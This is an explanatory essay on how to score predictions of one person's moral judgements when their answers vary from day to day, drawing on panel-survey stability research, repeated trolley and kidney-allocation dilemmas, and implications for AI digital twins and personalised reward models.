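# Scoring predictions of one person's moral views when their answers vary

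## What it means to predict a person's moral view

To predict a person's moral view is to say, before asking, how that person would answer a moral question, such as whether a kind lie is wrong or which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Pollsters have long forecast such answers for whole populations, and language models now make it practical to try the same for one individual. A researcher gives the model an interview with the person, or the person's answers to other questions, and asks it to reply as that person would. The researcher then compares the reply with the person's own answer. This comparison is harder to interpret because many people give different answers when asked the same moral question again.

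Suppose a researcher asks one person, on ten different days, whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The person says "wrong" on seven days and "not wrong" on the other three. A model predicts "wrong". If the researcher has a record of only one day's answer, the score depends on which day it was, because the prediction counts as correct for any of the seven days and as a mistake for any of the other three. On those three days, a rival model that predicted "not wrong" would appear more accurate.

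Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, point out that researchers who want to learn people's moral preferences for use in AI almost always survey each participant on only one occasion. When a model's prediction differs from a participant's answer, whoever scores the model then can't tell whether the model was wrong or the participant answered unusually that day.

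### Predictions, answers and agreement

A point prediction names one answer, such as "wrong", without giving probabilities. A probability forecast gives a probability for every possible answer, such as 70% for "wrong" and 30% for "not wrong". A person's answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which they would give each answer if a researcher asked them the same question many times under stated conditions. Ten answers are only enough to estimate this distribution, but from here on we assume that this person's probability of saying "wrong" is exactly 0.7.

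In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined repeatedly asking a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, and washing his brain after each question so that no answer could influence the next. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so his answers vary, and the proportion of favourable ones gives the probability that he answers favourably. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) explains that the brainwashing is needed because probability as a long-run frequency requires independent trials, and real people who are asked the same question again learn, tire and get used to the test. An answer distribution is therefore counterfactual, since it describes how a person would answer if earlier questions had no effect on them. Asking on ten separate days approximates it, but less well if the person remembers their earlier answers. The distribution for one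 wording over two weeks may also not hold for another wording, or over ten years.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the recorded answers. For this person, always predicting "wrong" gives an expected accuracy of 0.7, and always predicting "not wrong" gives 0.3. If the answers vary at random from day to day, no point prediction has an expected accuracy above 0.7, even when the forecaster knows the exact answer distribution. The remaining 0.3 appears as model error in an accuracy table, although it comes from variation in the person's answers.

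Test-retest agreement is the share of questions to which people give the same answer on two occasions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 US adults answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, and then answer it again two weeks later. The two sets of answers agreed 79.5% of the time. For the single question about the kind lie, the agreement to expect between two independent days is

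0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If a person answers "wrong" at random seven times in ten, their answers on a test and a retest will agree 58% of the time. A model that always predicts "wrong" will match a recorded answer 70% of the time, more often than the person's own retest does. This is because the retest compares one variable answer with another, while the model's prediction is constant. A model that imitated the person perfectly, also saying "wrong" at random seven times in ten, would match the recorded answer only 58% of the time.

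Park and colleagues score their simulations against the first round of answers, and they report that scoring against the second round leaves the ranking of their methods unchanged. With a thousand people and 150 questions, day-to-day chance variation in the answers largely cancels out when methods are compared, but it does not cancel out for one person on one question. Averaging also does not raise the limit of 0.7.

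Response instability, which describes the person alone, is the share of their answers that differ when a researcher repeats the same question. Boerstler and colleagues count departures from the person's more frequent answer, so someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. By that count, the person in the example is 70% stable and 30% unstable, but their answers on two random days would differ 42% of the time. The two methods give different figures for the same person, so comparing rates across studies requires checking how each one counts. In the second of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, between three and seven of roughly fifty participants were about as stable as the person in the example (at least 70% but below 80%) on each of three disputed choices between kidney patients.

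### Why the answers differ

Seven out of ten is only a count, and very different processes can produce it.

One explanation for varying answers is careless error, which *More than just noise* defines as a failure to read or properly process a question, so that the answer does not reflect the respondent's real position. Suppose someone firmly believes that kind lies are wrong but taps at random on some days. Random tapping yields "wrong" half the time, so this person would have to be inattentive on 60% of days to answer "wrong" 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). Researchers have ways to detect such inattention. Boerstler and colleagues used attention checks featuring patients whose lives a transplant would shorten, and excluded every session in which a participant failed one. In their second study, a window also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer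 than 2% of trials on the repeated questions. Carelessness probably accounts for some wavering in most surveys, but it is a poor explanation for a 70–30 split in someone who passes the checks.

Ambivalence is a better candidate. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* describes it as holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at the same time, and distinguishes it from neutrality, which is having no strong evaluation either way. Lying to spare someone's feelings can make people ambivalent. In the experiments of *Selective (dis)honesty*, people sometimes judged a kind liar to be more moral than someone who gave honest feedback, yet when choosing feedback for themselves, they preferred an honest provider to one who adjusted the truth to the listener. These are findings about groups, but one person could plausibly have both reactions. The political scientist John Zaller proposed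 that people carry many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are salient when they are asked. If a person thinks first of honesty on seven days in ten and of kindness on the other three, their answers will split in the same proportion.

On this account, the 0.7 is information about the person. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept something close to this view in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They study people's ratings of chatbot replies, which developers use to train the chatbots. They grant that a rater who prefers one reply in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They contrast this with a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view. One rater in their data scored the same routine reply to a "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Frequencies alone can't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude,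 because a person with no opinion about kind lies and a habit of picking the first option could also give the same answer 70% of the time.

The question's context can also change, even when the researcher regards the question as the same. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a request with the same meaning in different technical words. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, mention tiredness, alcohol and a smelly bin near the computer as possible influences from outside the question, but they did not test these and note that the evidence on each is mixed.

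Some changes in context justify a different answer. Suppose that on three of the ten days the questionnaire described the friend as someone who takes criticism badly. Participants in *Selective (dis)honesty* were more willing to choose a kind liar for such a recipient. A person who thinks "wrong, unless the friend is fragile" would say "wrong" seven times and "not wrong" three times without changing their view. The figure of 0.7 would come from pooling two questions, one where the probability of answering "wrong" is near 1 and one where it is near 0. A model given the version the person saw could predict every answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that an important difference in circumstances can justify a different judgement. The order in which two options appear on a screen is much harder to defend as a reason to judge differently.

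Finally, the person may really change their mind. Suppose that after the seventh day they see an honest remark hurt a friend badly and decide, on reflection, that some lies are permissible. Their answers are then seven of "wrong" followed by three of "not wrong". The total is the same as before, but "wrong" is now a bad prediction for day eleven, and so is a 70% chance of "wrong". A researcher who keeps only the total loses the evidence of this change.

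Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday owes an explanation, whereas nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. The person can give an explanation if they changed their mind for reasons, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expect such a change to last. Researchers can test for this by asking a third time, but the test takes time and is not decisive. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed participants who came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over several sessions of choosing between kidney patients. The participants may have been forming a considered view, which the researchers would call a legitimate change, or they may have been mentally fatigued. The researchers conclude that they can rarely tell which is true of a given individual,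 even from a long record of choices.

### What a prediction could aim at

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that much AI research treats preferences as stable things stored inside people, which choices merely reveal. For someone who says "wrong" every time, and would still say so after long thought, that assumption does little damage, because every sensible target gives the same answer. For the person at 0.7, a prediction could aim at any of four things:

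- The next answer is the word the person will give on the next occasion, slips and moods included.
- The answer distribution is the pair of probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, with which the person gives the two answers under the stated conditions.
- A stable attitude is a lasting position behind the answers, which carelessness and passing circumstances obscure.
- The reflective judgement is the view the person would reach after adjusting their verdicts on cases, their principles and their background theories until these fit together, a process that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

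The stable attitude is different from the "true score" of classical test theory, the standard mathematical treatment of psychological tests. Borsboom and colleagues describe an observed score O as the sum of a true score T and a random error E, where T is by definition the expected value of O over independent repetitions. If "wrong" is coded as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, this person's true score is 0.7, which gives their whole answer distribution in a single number. The firm but careless person and the ambivalent person both have this true score, although only the first is sure to have a hidden verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" that a better instrument could detect.

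How often a person gives an answer also doesn't determine what they would conclude on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes immediate wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. It also includes preferences about which of one's own motives should take priority. Someone asked on ten days may say "wrong" on seven of them out of habit, then decide after thinking it through that kindness should take priority. The other three answers would then be closer to what the person would endorse.

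### Who makes such predictions

Some survey researchers build digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person so that they can answer as that person would. The researchers hope to replace part of the expensive work of questioning people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites the Twin-2K-500 dataset, which has more than 500 responses per person. Basic twins reach an average accuracy of 71.7% on it, or about 87.7% of the human test-retest benchmark. Researchers usually score a twin by whether its answer matches the person's recorded answer, so the target is in effect one particular answer. For 200 of their participants, Park and colleagues also had the model state a probability for each option.

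Designers of systems that learn moral preferences want something more lasting than a single answer, because the system will act on what it learns. Boerstler and colleagues give the example of a doctor who one day wants medical resources spread equitably across hospitals and the next day wants them used to treat as many patients as possible, although nothing relevant has changed. A designer who asked only once would build one of the two policies without knowing that the doctor might equally have chosen the other. Pooling many doctors' answers would smooth out such reversals, but it would not help a tool meant to reflect one doctor's values. Keswani and colleagues ask whether such a system should match the earlier preference, the later one, an average or neither, and answer that it depends on why the preference changed.

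Developers who personalise AI models face the same difficulty with much less data on each person. Many train a reward model, which scores possible replies by how much a human rater would like them, and some now propose training a separate one for each person. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first find out whether the person has a stable preference. Developers can seldom check this with the widely used datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same reply twice.

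## What panel surveys show about the stability of values

In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves, usually months or years apart. Researchers have done this since at least the 1940s. Most of the classic panels were about politics, but some of their questions were also moral, such as whether the government should guarantee jobs or protect Black Americans from unfair treatment. So many people changed their answers between waves that political scientists have argued since 1964 about whether those people had opinions at all.

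### Fixed views and coin tosses

The political scientist Philip Converse started the debate about how stable people's opinions are, using University of Michigan interviews with the same American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Party loyalty was much more stable than any opinion on policy.

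Converse also noticed that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. He proposed instead that some people hold a fixed view on the question, while the rest have only what he called a non-attitude and answer at random. On this model, the 13 people in 20 who took the same side twice would be 6 with fixed views and 7 of the 14 who answer at random, since half of those would pick the same side twice by chance.

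Converse tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so the correlation between their 1958 and 1960 answers should be zero. (A correlation of 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly.) The people who had not switched would include some with fixed opinions and some who had given the same answer twice by chance, and the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual correlation was 0.004 for those who had switched and 0.49 for those who had not. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on this question.

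This fit is impressive, but it is for only one question, which Converse picked because it seemed the most likely to fit. The question was abstract, remote from most people's lives and the least stable in the survey. The other questions fitted somewhat worse, and for those he allowed for a small third group of people who had really changed their minds.

### Explanations that leave people with views

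Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Achen argued that people have stable attitudes, and that vague wording scatters their answers around them. After estimating this scatter and allowing for it in Converse's data, Achen found that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions. For example, someone who wants private power companies and public housing has a definite view on both, but no obvious way to answer the question about power and housing, which combines them. Achen points out that Converse had to rewrite his questions for members of Congress, who found the simple versions hard to answer.

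Achen's estimate assumes that the error is unrelated to the opinion. This can't be exactly right, because a person who strongly agrees can only err toward agreeing less. The problem probably isn't serious, since the results barely changed when Achen merged the answer categories, which should have made it worse. A larger problem is that the model doesn't explain what the error is. Zaller and Feldman (1992) complain in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that "error" makes up half or more of the variance in typical attitude questions, and that the word is then little more than another name for unexplained variance.

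Zaller and Feldman start from a panel of about 830 Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980, including whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should cut services to save money. When the answers were grouped into one side, the other side, the middle and "unsure", only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

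Their theory builds on Zaller's idea, described in the previous section, that people answer from whichever considerations (reasons for favouring one side) are salient. It adds that people average over these considerations when several come to mind, and that recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind.

Suppose 80% of a person's considerations favour the liberal side. If they answer from the first one that comes to mind, they will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. If they draw five independently and go with the majority, they will give it 94% of the time, even though their underlying mix of reasons is the same. This would explain why people who know more about politics, and who have more to say about each issue, tend to answer more consistently.

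Zaller and Feldman looked for the considerations directly in a survey of 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom were interviewed again in June. The questions covered job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and people also described what came to mind. Among those who did this before answering, roughly three quarters showed at least some conflict on each issue. One teacher emphatically wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

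People whose remarks supported both sides also changed their answers more often. On the question about aid to Black Americans, some people explained their answer after giving it. Of the 71 whose remarks all favoured one side, 96% gave the same answer in both months, compared with 4 of the 7 whose remarks were evenly split. The groups were small, and coders disagreed about 10% to 15% of the remarks, but the pattern was statistically significant in five of six comparisons.

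The pattern almost disappeared when Zaller and Feldman used the remarks from only one interview. Like the teacher, many people sounded consistent within each interview and contradicted themselves only across interviews. This makes a changeable answer hard to spot without asking again, because a person can give a confident, one-sided justification in May and an equally confident one for the opposite view in June.

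### Averaging many questions

In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder proposed reducing measurement error by averaging a person's answers to many questions on the same subject. They argued that most of the public's opinions are stable when measured this way, at least on broad areas of policy.

The arithmetic behind this is old. If each of *k* questions measures the same attitude with reliability ρ (the share of the variance in answers that is not error), and the errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

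*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Averaging six questions that each have a reliability of only 0.40 would give a score with a reliability of 2.4 / 3 = 0.80. Psychologists use the same principle in value questionnaires. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, combines several questions into a score for each concern. Shalom Schwartz's scales of basic values do the same for each value.

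A stable average over several questions is good evidence that a person has some lasting attitude in that area, but weaker evidence about how they will answer any one question. Someone could have a very steady average over six questions about honesty and still say that a kind lie is wrong on only seven days in ten. A researcher predicting the answer about the kind lie can't use the reliability of the average to judge how repeatable that answer is.

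### How three waves separate error from change

Suppose people answer a question in two waves and the answers correlate at 0.60. Error in the answers could have lowered the correlation, or people could really have changed. The correlation r12 between waves 1 and 2 is the reliability ρ multiplied by the stability s12, which is the correlation between people's true scores in the two waves. Two waves give only this one equation for two unknowns, so we can't tell error from real change. A correlation of 0.60 fits a reliability of 0.60 with no real change, a reliability of 0.75 with a stability of 0.80, or perfectly reliable answers with a stability of 0.60.

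The sociologist David Heise published a solution in 1969 that needs a third wave. Error lowers every correlation by the same factor, however far apart the waves are, whereas real change accumulates. If reliability is the same in every wave, this gives three equations:

r12 = ρ × s12

r23 = ρ × s23

r13 = ρ × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only ρ. With r12 = r23 = 0.60 and r13 = 0.54,

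reliability = r12 × r23 / r13 = 0.36 / 0.54 = 0.67,

stability from wave 1 to wave 3 = r13² / (r12 × r23) = 0.2916 / 0.36 = 0.81.

So a third of the variance in the answers is error, and the true scores correlate at 0.81 over the whole period, compared with 0.54 for the recorded answers. The R function described in R Documentation's *heise* calculates these figures, returning one reliability and three stabilities from any three waves.

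The method assumes that errors in different waves are unrelated, which fails if people remember what they said. It also assumes that change follows a Markov process, in which the third true score depends on the first only through the second. Someone who changes their mind after a scandal and drifts back two years later breaks this assumption. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that minor violations can bias the reliability estimate a lot, and that the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low. In the example above, if r13 had been 0.50 instead of 0.54, which could easily happen by chance with 500 people, the reliability would be 0.72 and the stability 0.69.

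Heise's method also shows how Converse and Achen could read the same data so differently. Suppose a yes-or-no question fits Converse's model, with 30% of people holding fixed views, split evenly between the two sides, and 70% answering at random each time. All three correlations are then 0.30, so the method gives a reliability of 0.30 and a stability of exactly 1. It counts people who answer at random as stable because their true score is always 0.5. Achen would conclude that attitudes are perfectly stable and the question is unreliable. Converse would say that most people have no attitude, and he objected that it makes little sense to call a question unreliable when it works perfectly for one group and fails completely for another.

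### How reliable moral questions are

*Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites Duane Alwin's 2007 analysis of the General Social Survey, which found an average reliability of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual ones. It also cites research, including Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings's 2016 study of the same survey's panels, that links lower reliability to attitude questions, particularly those about abstract or complex matters. By Alwin's averages, about a third of the variance in answers to a typical non-factual question is error, roughly as in the worked example.

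Reliability depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how much each person's answers vary, so a reliability of 0.67 does not mean that 67% of people repeat their answers. If half the population is like the person in the earlier example, who says "wrong" to the kind lie with probability 0.7, and the other half says "wrong" with probability 0.3, the reliability of the question is only 0.16. If the other half never says "wrong", it is 0.54. That person's answers are equally variable in both populations, so we can't infer from a published reliability how much any one respondent's answers vary.

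The panels suggest that people's answers to moral questions are more stable than their answers to many other attitude questions, though most of this evidence is indirect. In Converse's data, the most stable policy opinions concerned school desegregation and fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, with guaranteed employment close behind. Opinions on foreign aid were less stable. Converse explained the difference by proposing that people have feelings about familiar groups even when they know little about policy. Zaller and Feldman expect more stability on "doorstep" issues, which are close enough to daily life that most people think about them routinely. They cite a 1979 discussion of moral issues by Converse and Gregory Markus as support.

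If the advantage comes from familiarity, it should be largest for moral questions that people have met before, such as abortion or lying to a friend. It might not extend to an invented dilemma about kidney patients, which most respondents have never considered.

### Most changes do not last

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how people change by looking at whether those who answer differently in the second wave keep the new answer in the third or return to the old one. In the active updating model, people update their previous answer with what they have experienced since, so a change lasts until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline, and current events move their answers away from it only temporarily.

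One of the survey's questions is whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who does not work. Suppose someone disagrees in the first wave and agrees in the second, after making friends with several working mothers. Active updating predicts that the person will probably still agree in the third wave. On the settled dispositions model, the second answer should get no more weight than the first in predicting the third.

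Kiley and Vaisey tested the models on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey's panels between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fit the settled dispositions model better. Most of the apparent change was short-lived or measurement error, and few adults seem to have changed their views in a lasting way. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on high-profile issues, and in public behaviour such as going to church.

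In the settled dispositions model, a person's baseline is stable, but their answers can still vary. Someone whose chance of saying "wrong" stays at seven in ten fits the model perfectly. Kiley and Vaisey stress that the model allows for people who answer almost at random. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* examines whether people who return to a baseline have durable opinions or put together a temporary answer each time from stored considerations. For prediction, the finding mostly means that old answers are worth keeping. When a person's two recorded answers conflict, there is usually little reason to treat the newer one as their real view.

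This may not hold over longer periods. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, argues that the case for stability comes from short panels and conflicts with growing evidence from long-running ones that people change after major life transitions. A panel that follows each person for four years will record relatively few of these transitions.

Taking part in a panel can also change people's answers. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) compared people who had been in the General Social Survey's panels for different lengths of time and found convincing evidence that earlier interviews affected later answers to at least some questions. For example, a person asked for their view on euthanasia may think about it afterwards.

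### Changes within a single survey

Jenke and King (2026) point out in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that people in a panel may remember their answers if the gap between surveys is short, and that something relevant may have changed if the gap is long. People also drop out, and those who stay may be more consistent than those who leave. Jenke and King try to avoid these problems by repeating a question within one survey. In most of their surveys, participants chose between two hypothetical political candidates, each described by a list of attributes, then made several similar choices before seeing the first pair again. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 participants mentioned seeing a repeated question.

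Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer when asked to choose between the same invented candidates again a few minutes later. The rate was similar in one of the earliest panels, from Elmira, New York, in 1948, where between 11% and 33% of people changed their reported vote choice within a month (the range allows for people who dropped out). The similarity is surprising, since people have far more time to change their minds in a month. It suggests that much of the instability in longer panels is not real change, although choosing between invented candidates is a very different task from deciding how to vote in a real presidential election.

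Jenke and King argue that neither older explanation is enough. They reject the non-attitudes explanation because decades of research have found consistent patterns in public opinion that random answers could not produce. They tested the measurement-error explanation by giving some people older wordings of four election-survey questions and others improved wordings, and found no significant difference in instability. They also put the same question immediately before both appearances of the repeated choice, so that the same considerations would be fresh each time, and this made almost no difference. They conclude that much of the variation is intrinsic, meaning that people decide partly at random even when they know what they prefer.

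People in one experiment were told that one candidate had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and were asked to vote for four separate offices. Choosing that candidate every time gives the best chance of being right, yet 45% of people did not vote consistently. Across eight experiments of this kind, an average of 50.5% did not.

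## Moral dilemmas put to the same people several times

Some researchers have asked the same people about the same hypothetical cases again after a few days or weeks. Most people will have learned nothing new that is relevant in that time, so a changed answer is less likely to reflect a changed view than it is in a long panel survey.

### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Several of these experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save a group of people by causing one person's death. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists call approval of the sacrifice the utilitarian answer because the sacrifice results in fewer deaths.

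Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested whether people who give utilitarian answers keep giving them. In their first study, 122 adults said yes or no to a sacrifice in five dilemmas, in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, 130 and 327 people made 32 judgements in eight contexts known to affect how readily people approve of a sacrifice, and they largely kept their rank relative to one another. Helzer and colleagues conclude that moral judgements are robustly consistent, at least on this dimension.

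Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong retested people after six to eight days and also found a correlation of 0.66, but theirs was the average of six correlations, one for each dilemma, which ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. Helzer and colleagues averaged the answers before calculating the correlation, which cancels out some of the error. By the formula in the previous section, an average of five questions can reach a reliability of 0.66 when each question has a reliability of only 0.28. This assumes that one general attitude is the only lasting influence on the answers. If people also have lasting views about particular dilemmas, the reliability for a single dilemma would be higher than 0.28, but it could still be well below 0.66.

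A correlation also doesn't show how many people changed sides, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted them. Their 288 participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On an average dilemma, 49% of people gave a different rating the second time. For 14%, the rating crossed the midpoint, which the researchers call a reversal, and moved by an average of 3.6 points. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

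The two kinds of measure can rank the same dilemma differently. In one dilemma, people judge whether a surgeon should kill a patient to save five others with the patient's organs. Only 8% of people reversed their rating, the fewest for any dilemma, but the correlation of 0.61 was below average. The correlation was probably lower because most people reject this sacrifice, which leaves few lasting differences between people for it to measure.

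The 14% reversal rate came from many people changing sides on one or two dilemmas each. Of the participants, 46% reversed none of their six ratings, a third reversed one, and about a fifth reversed two or more. If 72% of people had never changed sides and the other 28% had chosen a side at random every time, the overall rate would also have been 14%, but about 72% of people would have reversed none of their ratings. A similar rate could also arise if everyone had a 92% chance of giving their usual answer, since 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 is about 0.15.

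### Whether people had reasons to change

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to know whether people had changed their judgements because they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them. Changes made for those reasons should last, so the researchers asked a third time after another six to eight days, and 241 people gave usable answers. Most of the changes did not look lasting. The odds of reversing a rating between the second and third sessions were about five times higher for people who had already reversed it between the first and second. Applied to the whole sample, that is very roughly a 32% chance for those who had just reversed and 9% for everyone else. People seem to have stayed unsure about particular dilemmas.

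The participants' own reports also suggest that most reversals did not come from reasons. Almost half had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16% reported changing their mind as a result. These people accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. That figure probably overstates the share that came from reasons, since it includes all their reversals, although people are often wrong about why they changed an answer.

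Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also gave participants three short tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking, on the theory that reflective people would revise their judgements more often. The scores barely predicted how often participants did so. This is weaker evidence, because one of the tests was unreliable and because a reflective person might have settled their view of trolley problems years ago.

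*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared the dilemmas with ordinary moral statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, using a panel of 127 people that other researchers had followed for several years. Depending on the type of statement, 13% to 20% of answers reversed over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. These rates are close to the 14% for sacrificial dilemmas after one week. The samples and rating scales differed, but if most reversals were lasting changes of mind, we would expect many more of them over two and a half years than over a week. The similar rates also suggest that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are not unusually changeable, even though philosophers designed the dilemmas to be hard.

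The argument from persistence depends on reasoned changes lasting, and two experiments with chatbots offer some support for this. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas. A week later, the participants discussed each dilemma with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences, and they judged the dilemmas once more two weeks after that. They moved towards their chatbot's position, and over half of the difference between the two groups remained at the end. The difference in reliance on rules shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations, and the difference in reliance on consequences shrank from 0.98 to 0.73.

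Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also found changes that lasted two weeks, in a sample of 53 people, 47 of whom returned. Their chatbot tried to lower ratings of immorality that were above the middle of the scale and to raise those below it. But extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle on a second asking anyway, because answers vary. The comparison cases had an average rating close to the middle, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation. Both experiments tested changes that followed an argument from someone else, and a conclusion a person reaches alone might last for a longer or shorter time.

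### The same two patients, ten times

Two sessions can show that an answer changed, but they provide little information about how often one person would give each answer. Boerstler and colleagues came closer to measuring this by asking the same people up to ten times in two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two invented patients who needed the same kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study.

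The samples were small. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested. The N of 57 or 156 in some of their analyses is the number of person-scenario pairs, three for each person.

In one comparison, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had been waiting for five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had been waiting for three and had no elderly dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues call a comparison controversial when less than 75% of choices go to the same patient.

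Boerstler and colleagues report in their abstract that people departed from their usual choice in around 10% to 18% of answers to controversial comparisons. The averages for the four comparisons that met their definition of controversial range from 10% to 14%. The rate for uncontroversial comparisons was about 1%. Even if random tapping caused all of that 1%, people would have tapped at random on only about 2% of trials, too few to explain a 14% rate on the harder comparisons.

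To compare these figures with the reversals in sacrificial dilemmas, we have to convert them, as with the kind lie, into how often two answers differ. For someone who gives their usual answer with probability *s*, that is 2*s*(1 − *s*). Averaged over a group of people, this is

2 × (mean of *s* − square of the mean − variance of *s*).

For the least stable comparison, the mean was 0.858 and the standard deviation 0.141, so the chance that two answers from the same person differ is 2 × (0.858 − 0.736 − 0.020) = 0.20, or 20%. The same calculation gives 14% to 19% for the other three comparisons. So two answers from the same person on controversial kidney choices differ about as often as, or slightly more often than, ratings of a sacrificial dilemma reverse.

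### Close calls

People were least stable when the choice was close for them personally. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score by multiplying each characteristic by the weight that the participant seems to put on it, then adding up the results. The model assumes that

log (probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = score of A − score of B.

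If the two patients' scores differed by 3, a person would choose the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time. If they differed by 0.85, the rate would be only 70%, the same rate at which the person in the earlier example calls a kind lie wrong. The researchers estimated the weights from each participant's choices. On controversial comparisons, the difference between the two scores correlated at 0.43 with how stable the participant's answers were.

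The number of characteristics on which the patients differed mattered much less. In the second study, patients differed on five characteristics in one uncontroversial comparison and in all three controversial ones, but stability was 99% on the first and 86% to 88% on the others. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on the comparison described above, so haste doesn't explain the changes either.

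A close call may mean that the person is indifferent between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person could pick a different patient each day while following the same strategy. Participants had to choose one of the patients, so they had no way to report indifference. Close calls reveal the most about how a person weighs one characteristic against another, but the answers to them are the least likely to repeat, which makes the person's priorities harder to learn.

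### Stable answers and stable models

Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. The study had five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight characteristics, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and only 132 of those completed all five. The 404 people answered each repeated comparison 6 to 10 times.

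People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most stable on the two comparisons where seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient. These percentages understate the variation somewhat, because the researchers inferred each person's usual answer from the same few answers. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would appear 66% stable on average, since whichever patient came up more often would count as their usual choice.

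The repeated comparisons measure response stability, which is how consistently someone answers the same question. Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people kept the same priorities across all their choices, which they call model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to a person's 60 choices in one session and another to the choices in a later session. They then counted how often the two models predicted the same choice for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for chance:

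model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A person can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, someone who gradually stops caring about patients' working hours might still give the same answers to all six repeated comparisons. In practice, the two measures were correlated (0.65). Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

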